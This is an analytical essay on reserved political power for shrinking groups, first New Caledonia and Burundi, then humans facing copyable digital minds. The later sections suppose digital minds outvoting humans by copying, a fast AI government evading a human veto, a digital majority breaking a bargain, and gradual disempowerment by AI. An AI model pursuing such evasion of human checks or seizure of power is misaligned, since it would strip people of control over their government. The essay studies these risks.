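In 2024 the French government tried, without an agreement with the pro-independence FLNKS, to open New Caledonia's provincial electoral roll to everyone born in the territory and anyone who had lived there for ten years, about 25,000 people. Riots broke out in May as the National Assembly debated the bill. The riots killed 14 people and caused more than two billion euros of damage, according to AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron suspended the reform in June, and a new government dropped it in October.

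Eighteen politicians from both sides signed a new agreement at Bougival, near Paris, on 12 July 2025. According to the French Senate's summary (2026), the constitutional bill based on it would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with wider powers, its own nationality and a new provincial electorate. The FLNKS rejected the agreement in August, while UNI, a moderate independence group, supported it. A supplementary agreement followed on 16 January 2026, and the Senate passed the bill on 24 February. On 2 April the National Assembly voted by 190 to 107 to reject it without debate. Emmanuel Tjibaou, the Kanak deputy who moved the rejection, told the journalist Maclellan that "Bougival is dead". Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) describes opposition to the bill ranging from the left to the far-right Rassemblement National.

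By then the provincial elections, due in May 2024, were two years late. France could not postpone them again, so parliament widened the roll in a much smaller way. According to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), the new law added 10,575 people born in the territory. Congress gave a favourable opinion on 18 May, and the Constitutional Council cleared the law on 28 May. Together with young people who would have qualified anyway, the new voters raised the roll from 169,000 in 2019 to about 192,500.

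The vote on 28 June was calm, with some 2,400 police and gendarmes deployed. In Congress, the main loyalist list rose from 19 seats to 24, four short of a majority, and the independence parties again won 26. Éveil océanien, a party founded to represent people from Wallis and Futuna, two other French Pacific islands, rose from three to four. But a moderate loyalist party lost all its seats, so the non-independence side was one seat down overall, as DNC's *Provinciales 2026* (2026) noted. The extra voters do not seem to have shifted the balance between the blocs, although a party can add many votes in the South without gaining seats elsewhere. Decloitre (2026), in *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia’s provincial elections*, reported that France planned to resume talks with the parties.

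#### The Kanak and the loyalist cases

Kanak supporters of the closed roll argue that immigration under French rule made them a minority in their own country, and that voters who arrived later should not decide its future. France did encourage settlement there in the early 1970s, partly to weaken calls for independence. Supporters also see the roll as a term of the peace settlement that Paris cannot change without their consent. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, FLNKS speakers in Congress accused France of imposing the Bougival accord by force and recalled the violence of the 1980s and the 2024 bill.

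Loyalists reply that people who have lived in the territory for twenty years pay its taxes and send their children to its schools, yet cannot vote for the assemblies that run the territory. This group grows every year, which makes a rule designed for a transition harder to defend. Loyalists also say the transition is over, since voters rejected independence in referendums in 2018, 2020 and 2021. Independence parties do not accept the 2021 result because they boycotted the vote after France refused to delay it for mourning during the Covid epidemic.

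The overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, defended Bougival for the French government in the April debate by saying that five of the territory's six political parties had approved it (Asia Pacific Report, *French National Assembly rejects New Caledonia's constitutional reform*). But counting parties is a poor test of consent here, because the sixth, the FLNKS, leads the community that the rule protects. It won 16 of the 26 independence seats in June. Still, the loyalists' complaint would remain even if the FLNKS never agreed to a change, and its consent cannot be the only thing that matters to people who have no vote.

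### Burundi's review without a decision

The Tutsi minority dominated Burundi's army and governments for most of the period after independence in 1962. After the murder of the elected Hutu president in 1993, a civil war killed well over 150,000 people. The Arusha Agreement of August 2000, and the 2005 constitution based on it, gave Hutu 60% and Tutsi 40% of the places in the government and the National Assembly, and divided the security forces equally between the two groups. The Twa, who are less than 1% of the population, received three seats in each house.

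The census does not record ethnicity, so the population shares are estimates. The table uses 80% for Hutu and 15% for Tutsi, which a member of the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination cited in November 2025.

| Institution | Hutu share | Tutsi share | Hutu ratio | Tutsi ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and National Assembly | 60% | 40% | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| Security forces | 50% | 50% | 0.63 | 3.33 |
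| Senate elected in 2025 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0.48 | 2.56 |

Burundi's 2018 constitution kept the quotas, which give Tutsi more seats than their share of the population would, but ended Tutsi members' power to block laws in the National Assembly. Laws used to need a two-thirds majority, so the Tutsi members, with 40% of the seats, could block any of them. Ordinary laws now need an absolute majority and the most important ones three-fifths, which the other 60% of members can supply on their own.

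Article 289 of the same constitution gives the Senate five years from the creation of the new institutions to evaluate the quotas "in order to end or extend" them. The starting date was unclear. The Egmont Institute (2020) showed that many of the old institutions stayed in place until the 2020 elections, which would put the deadline in 2025. The Senate opened its review on 31 July 2023, five years after voters had approved the constitution.

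Accounts of the opening session conflict. Le Renouveau (2023), a government newspaper, reported that speakers agreed it was too early to abolish the quotas. Some wanted the truth commission and the land commission to finish their work first, and the Twa representatives asked for a larger place in the system. *Warundi wapinga mfumo wa kuendesha nchi kikabila* (2023), a Swahili report by the German broadcaster DW, said that many participants favoured abolition. At a later session most ministry officials opposed it, and in September 2023 party and civil-society representatives were divided. *Burundi's quota for women in politics has had mixed results*, published in The Conversation, found that the review lacked rigour and transparency, so these sessions are not good evidence of what most Burundians think.

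Burundi's parties disagreed over the ethnic quotas. Gabriel Banzawitonde, who leads a small party, told DW (*Burundi : quid des quotas ethniques ?*, 2023) that the country should appoint people for their competence. Olivier Nkurunziza, the president of UPRONA, the old ruling party, answered that abolition would open the door to extremists, and that what mattered was whether anyone respected the quotas. A Senate inquiry had found that none of the institutions it visited met the required ethnic balance. Hutu were under-represented in the middle and lower grades, Tutsi in management, and Twa were almost absent.

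The review has not led to any announced decision. In November 2025, Foreign Minister Edouard Bizimana told the UN committee that the 60:40 and 50:50 rules still applied, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Commend Burundi* (2025). A committee member said the committee had received reports that Hutu made up 90% of the security forces. Bizimana's delegation replied that the committee's information did not reflect the situation on the ground. Neither claim is easy to check without published figures. In October 2026 parliament extended the truth commission's mandate for four years, according to UA.News' *Парламент Бурунді продовжив мандат Комісії з питань істини та примирення*. If politicians still want the commission to finish first, the quotas could last until at least 2030.

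Burundi's ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, a former Hutu rebel movement, has gained control over who fills the reserved seats. *La consolidation de l’autoritarisme à l’épreuve de la fragilité macroéconomique persistante* (Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana, 2026) reports that the electoral commission accepted the lists of only two of 25 parties and coalitions without reservations for the 2025 legislative elections. The CNDD-FDD won every contested seat. In July it also took all 13 Senate seats, five of them for Tutsi, according to International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025). The Senate met its quota exactly, but no Tutsi senator belongs to an independent party.

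Vandeginste and Raffoul, in a policy brief on the review, credit the quotas with making ethnicity less prominent in politics after the war, but conclude that the ruling party has evaded and eroded them. Both judgements can be true, because a party with members from every group gives voters fewer reasons to choose by ethnicity and can also fill the Tutsi places with loyalists.

### When politicians do nothing

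The main difference between the four designs is what happens if the parties cannot agree on a change.

| Place | Result of doing nothing | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| South Tyrol | The next count resets the shares | Nobody gains much |
| India | The seats expire | Opponents of reserved seats |
| New Caledonia | The roll stays closed | Independence parties |
| Burundi | The quotas stay, with or without a review | The ruling party, which chooses who fills them |

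In India, the deadline forces a vote every ten years, and a group with enough votes wins it. A small community is safer if its guarantee continues until a majority votes to end it. Burundi's clause required a review but set no consequence for failing to decide, so politicians could hold consultations and leave the rule unchanged. If the drafters wanted to force a decision, they needed to specify what would happen at the end of the five years.

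Regular recounts also keep each adjustment small. South Tyrol's 2024 count moved nine jobs in every thousand to Italian speakers. In New Caledonia, a backlog had built up over seventeen years of closure, and the 2024 bill would have enlarged the roll of some 180,000 by about a seventh at once. The protected group has more reason to resist such a large change before it happens, as in the two-period example of a group that strikes first. The 2026 law enlarged the roll by about 6%, with the support of Congress, and no comparable violence followed. But the two changes differed in size, in local consent and in the number of police on the streets, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

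A recount reduces the power of a shrinking community, which may therefore refuse one. South Tyrol limits this loss for the Ladins, its smallest group, by guaranteeing them representation in the provincial council regardless of the count. It also has a count of its groups to rely on, while Lebanon has avoided a census since 1932 and Burundi's census does not record ethnicity.

South Tyrol's peace is weak evidence that recounting quotas prevents conflict, because much else favoured peace. Austria spoke for the German speakers in negotiations with Italy until the two states declared their dispute settled in 1992, and the province keeps about nine-tenths of the taxes raised there. India is weak evidence on whether demographic change breaks a settlement, because the population shares of its Scheduled Castes and Tribes moved slowly and neither group had an army or a neighbouring state behind it.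 Burundi provides no evidence on that question, because nobody has measured its ethnic shares since the quotas began.

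## Reserving political power for humans if digital minds can be copied

South Tyrol keeps its job quotas in step with its population by counting people about every ten years, which works because its language groups change size slowly. It would not work in a state where many inhabitants were digital minds, meaning software-based minds with interests of their own, because anyone with enough computer hardware could copy them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University, argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that population changes that take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. They concluded that once digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including control of welfare payments and property law.

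Nobody has shown that any existing AI system is such a mind, and the two men think it is not obvious whether current systems are conscious to any degree. But if such minds appear, humans would be like a community that expects its share of the population to shrink, and would have to settle what to reserve while they still had enough votes to do so.

### One vote each

Suppose that in an electorate of one million, one party leads another by 520,000 votes to 480,000. If copies can vote, the losing party can win by paying for 40,001 copies of a digital mind that reliably supports it. If a copy costs $10 a day to run and has to exist only on election day, reversing the result costs about $400,000. A law that voters must have existed for a year would raise the price to $146 million, which some parties could still afford. The other party would respond with copies of its own, and the result would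 depend on which party could pay for more.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds to support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds.

Humans could lose their majority even if nobody tried to buy an election. Suppose digital minds are 1% of the population and double in number every year, while the human population stays the same. By the drift formula, the ratio of humans to digital minds starts at 99 to 1 and halves each year. The table also shows what would happen if humans had a fixed half of the seats.

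| Years | Human share of population | Human ratio with 50% of seats | Seats per human, as a multiple of seats per digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 75.6% | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 43.6% | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 166 | 331 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 5,300 | 10,600 |

Humans lose their majority after a little over six and a half years. If digital minds started at 0.1% of the population, humans would lose it only about three years later. The growth rate matters far more, and the rate used here is invented. Copying would slow when hardware or electricity ran short, and if doubling took three years instead of one, the ten years in the table would become thirty. Even then, the gap between the growth rates of digital minds and humans would be about 23 percentage points a year. The largest gap between communities in Fiji, after the coups, was 2.4 points.

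### What humans could reserve

The simplest proposal is to keep every vote for humans, which is the law everywhere today. Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in advance. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* counts such bills in twelve states since 2022, and those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed. According to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), Tennessee's version excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026.

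Legislators have had concerns other than elections. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law (Meeker 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*) and bar them from being spouses, managers or property owners (*Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*). Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, told a news site that courts must be able to blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What’s Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood?*).

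The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that every such law closes the question permanently. That is too strong as a legal claim, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by simple majority, just as New Zealand's parliament could abolish the Māori seats. Such a law may still be close to permanent in practice, because only the people it favours could vote to repeal it. The median expert forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) was that 30% of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm, though the forecasts varied widely.

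Reserving seats for humans would guarantee them a share of the legislature while still letting digital minds vote. If constitutional amendments needed the support of two-thirds of members, humans would need just over a third of the seats to protect their quota, however small their share of the population. A separate human chamber could also block ordinary laws.

A human veto would do the same without any seats. As in Cyprus, it would be most dangerous where a law expires unless both sides agree to replace it, so the drafters would have to keep old laws in force during a dispute. They would also have to account for speed, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. For a mind running a thousand times faster, a thirty-day wait for a human vote would feel like 82 years, so a government of such minds would have a strong reason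 to get around the veto.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes a duplicate should share one vote with it. A mind that makes 999 copies of itself would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so it couldn't win elections by copying itself. If the minds later merged, their fractions would add up again. But the rule needs a register of who descends from whom, and it doesn't settle how many votes a newly designed mind should have. If every new design gets a full vote, a company can train a thousand slightly different ones. And a copy that has lived separately for ten years, with its own work and opinions, would still have a thousandth of a vote. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulated people, wrote that full votes for every copy would severely restrict copying, and that the alternative was a huge majority of copies without votes.

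Limits on copying would slow the growth of the digital population without changing the voting rules. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring creators to post a bond to cover the needs of new minds, or issuing a quota of permits. If digital minds start at 1% of the population and grow by 10% a year instead of doubling, humans keep their majority for 48 years. At 1% a year, they keep it for about 460. These limits would be hard to enforce because a copy takes up no visible room. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, perhaps with digital inspectors that report crimes and then discard their memories of everything else. Other countries would have to apply similar limits, or the copying would move there.

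The last proposal is to protect human property. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide future resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. They think the third would be almost as good for each side as its preferred division, because digital minds would make the total so much larger. The conclusion depends heavily on that growth. If total wealth became a million times greater, 0.01% would be a hundred times everything that exists now, but if it grew less than ten thousand times, humans would end up poorer than they are today. In their later paper, they suggest that humanity might control 10% of resources, though they find this harder to defend than guaranteeing everyone a fantastically good life.

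The stability condition is a reason to prefer the smaller claim. If the digital majority were certain to win after breaking the bargain, it would keep the bargain only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as the human share was worth. Protecting a human claim to half of everything would therefore take an enormous deterrent, while a very small one could protect a claim to a ten-thousandth.

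In Fiji, the clans' title to land outlasted the seat quotas, partly because it did not determine who governed. Human property might be safer than human seats for the same reason, but state benefits would not be. In the invented case, a fund that paid everyone $1,000 a month at the start would pay each recipient $89 a month after ten years if it did not grow and had to pay every digital mind the same amount. Wealth also may not keep its owners powerful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

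### The case against permanent exclusion

*Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper in political philosophy, argues in detail that excluding digital minds would wrong them. It starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's account of a just society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal persons. For Rawls, a person needs two "moral powers": the ability to understand principles of justice and act from them, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life good. The paper argues that a future AI system could have both without being sentient, or able to feel anything, although it holds that today's systems have neither in full.

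Suppose digital minds work alongside humans, obey the rules and help to produce more than either group could alone. Suppose humans still refuse them any share of the gains or any political say, because nobody can confirm that they are sentient. The paper sums up this offer as "we get everything, you get nothing". Nobody could expect an equal to accept such terms. Requiring proof of sentience is also unfair, since no human can prove it to a determined sceptic either.

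*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the political point with an imaginary AI system called Emma, whose mind works much like an adult human's. Laws and economic rules govern her, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and her makers do not let her form political views in case they annoy customers. The European Court of Human Rights upheld a comparable complaint by Ibrahim Aziz in Cyprus.

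Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the comparison between reserving power for humans and racial supremacy. They reply in part that a rule may treat digital minds differently if we would accept the same rule for humans in their situation. If people could produce exact duplicates of themselves at will, nobody would let elections be decided by who could afford the most duplicates, and we would probably limit births if a couple could have a baby every few minutes. This reply is convincing, but only for rules about copying. It justifies making copies share a vote or requiring permits to copy, but not denying a vote to a mind that has never copied itself.

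Another reply is that communities may put their own members first, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom themselves object that a digital mind that works as an administrator or a personal assistant may belong to a community more fully than a human stranger on another continent.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds that want to uphold human privileges. Unlike Lebanese Muslims, who inherited a promise that others had made for them, these minds would sincerely endorse the arrangement from the start. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so Shulman and Bostrom think it may be reasonable to choose ones with good results. The worry is that this makes consent worthless. In their later paper, they warn that engineered consent does not reliably protect AI systems, especially if an unusually compliant mind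 can be copied into an exploited underclass. Employers would want to copy minds that were content to have no vote.

Humans could also avoid the problem by not creating such minds at all. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which many political and civil organisations endorsed, says that "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody should design systems that deserve it. If nobody built such systems, denying AI legal personhood would wrong nobody. *Artificial Persons* leaves open whether we ought to create artificial persons, but holds that we must respect them once they exist. The declaration's two demands therefore depend on each other, while the state laws contain only the ban on legal personhood.

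Digital minds excluded from political power could still have other legal rights. Corporations hold property and make contracts without voting. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* quotes an expert, Froomkin, who calls it "convenient" to treat corporations as persons for such purposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, because these rights could prevent massive injustice. It adds that some rights could make a gradual or sudden takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues for keeping the options open.

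Temporary exclusion is easier to defend than permanent exclusion, but in New Caledonia the case for a closed roll weakened as the excluded group grew. In the invented case, a human-only roll would go from excluding 1% of the population to 91% in ten years. An expiry date like India's might not help much, since an all-human parliament would probably keep renewing the rule.

Including digital minds in politics need not mean giving them equal votes. *Artificial Persons* rejects simply extending existing rights to minds that can split and merge, and asks how many votes such an entity should cast. It suggests that humans and artificial persons might need separate constitutions and relate to each other somewhat as peoples do. Its argument for inclusion rules out giving these minds nothing, but a reserved human share could be part of an arrangement that both sides had reason to accept.

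### Humans as a shrinking community

Earlier communities that bargained for fixed shares had some advantages that humans would lack, and a few disadvantages that humans might escape.

The first difference is speed, which hurts humans badly. The Christian share of Lebanon's register fell from 58.5% to 35.4% in 74 years. In the invented case, the same change in the odds would take about 16 months. The growing side in the earlier bargaining example took about 45 years to become strong enough to gain from a break, but at this pace it would take less than eight months. Recounts would not keep up either, because keeping each adjustment as small as South Tyrol's latest, nine jobs in every thousand, would require a recount every 19 days when humans and digital minds were about equal in number.

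Humans would start out in control of the army and the civil service, much as the iTaukei did in Fiji. This helps them, because no majority can easily take a guarantee away from people who are armed. It also tempts them to strike first, as the two-period example predicts, and digital minds would know that. iTaukei soldiers did not hand their jobs to Indo-Fijians as the population changed, but human governments might well replace their soldiers and clerks with AI systems, because these would be cheaper and rival states would be doing the same. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to supervise any AI security forces jointly, partly to prevent coups. Burundi divided its forces equally between Hutu and Tutsi for a similar reason, but Tutsi officers could watch and understand Hutu officers as fellow human beings.

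No outside state could act as guarantor for humanity. Greece and Turkey, as guarantors of Cyprus, were each allied to one community, but they had armies that the Cypriots did not control. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. The less capable side could design the system and the more capable side inspect it, which lowers the risk that the designer hides something the inspector cannot find. If this worked, humans would have a better guarantor than Turkish Cypriots had, since it could not lose an election or acquire new interests. But Bostrom and Shulman say a treaty bot would need at least human-level intelligence for many purposes. A weaker side may be unable to design one, and the treaty bot would itself be a digital mind. Humans would have to build it while they could still judge whether it was sound.

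Counting digital minds causes more trouble than counting people did in Lebanon, where the choice of whom to count changed the Christian ratio by about a fifth. A state might have one million humans and firms that own 1,000 different digital minds, with 5,000 copies of each. One copy in five might be running at any moment, each thinking ten times as fast as a person.

| Basis of the count | Digital population | Human share | Human ratio with 50% of seats |
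|---|---|---|---|
| Each different mind once | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.50 |
| Copies running now | 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| All stored copies | 5,000,000 | 16.7% | 3.00 |
| Running copies, weighted by speed | 10,000,000 | 9.1% | 5.50 |

A formula like New Zealand's could not work until both sides had agreed on which of the four figures to use, and a firm could change three of them overnight. The lack of an agreed count may help humans who hold a fixed share. Lebanese Christians have benefited from the lack of a new census, and a digital majority that could not agree on its own size would find it harder to organise around a demand. Humans could also fix the ratio of seats regardless of any count, as the drafters of Cyprus's constitution did.

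The boundary between humans and digital minds looks clearer than the one between language groups in South Tyrol, where a bilingual person can declare as German or Italian, because today anyone can tell a human from a program by examining the body. The boundary would blur if people could have their brains scanned and run as software. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument for treating different minds differently does not apply to such emulations. If emulations stayed on the human roll and every copy had a full vote, one of them could copy itself a million times, and the quota would protect whoever owned the hardware the copies ran on. A rule that a person's copies share that person's vote would prevent this, and humans could adopt it for themselves long before any digital mind had a vote.

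It is also uncertain whether digital minds would vote together. Lebanon's sects never did for long. According to Shulman and Bostrom, some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. Several rival groups of them might therefore compete for human votes, which would give humans influence in the way Horowitz hoped. But Bostrom and Shulman also expect that copying could produce whole populations with identical motives, some of them willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. If copies of one such mind made up 30% of the electorate, they would form a larger and more disciplined bloc than any party in Lebanon or Fiji, which would hurt humans unless the bloc's aims happened to suit them.

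Humans would probably not be one bloc either. A company that owned a million copies might use their votes against other humans, as Burundi's ruling party uses loyal Tutsi members to fill Tutsi seats. Human-only voting would prevent this, but reserving seats for humans without regulating who chose them would not.

### Power that no seat quota reaches

In every proposal so far, digital minds gain power by voting, or might if they could vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, in which AI systems have no vote, and perhaps no interests, but do most of the work of the state and the economy. Humans could then hold every seat and cast every vote. The representation ratio would be exactly 1, because the state would recognise no other population.

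*Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people could lose political power as governments come to need them less. Governments need taxes, so they invest in education and tolerate demands from the people who pay. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and people to write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems supplied most of the revenue and staffed these services, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil income and have less reason to listen to their taxpayers. Politicians might still hold office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means.

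Power has sometimes shifted without any change in seats. Hezbollah used its weapons to gain a veto over major decisions in 2008, while the number of Shia deputies stayed the same. Officials can also check a ruler by refusing to carry out orders, so a state that replaced them with obedient software would lose this protection even if its parliament never changed.

A quota for human jobs would address the problem more directly than a quota for human seats. The state could reserve a share of judicial, police and senior government posts for people, as Cyprus tried to reserve 30% of its civil service for Turkish Cypriots. That quota failed partly because it relied on Greek Cypriot officials to fill the posts. A human quota would have a different weakness, since each reserved post would cost more than the software that could replace the person in it. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about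 all such limits, including rules that require human oversight or restrict what AI systems may own. The more economic value a rule gives up, the more people gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

They also want researchers to measure the loss directly, for example by tracking the share of major business decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. These figures would be hard to interpret, because a manager who uses software for advice and one who merely approves its decisions look the same from outside. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The ten years of doubling depend on the same assumption. If progress stopped after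 five years, humans would still be three-quarters of the population and would win any vote that divided them from digital minds, but the AI systems already working in the ministries would remain.

The American exclusion laws mostly don't cover the informal power of AI systems. Ohio's bill would stop an AI system from legally being a company's manager, but a company could comply by appointing a human manager who signed whatever the system recommended.
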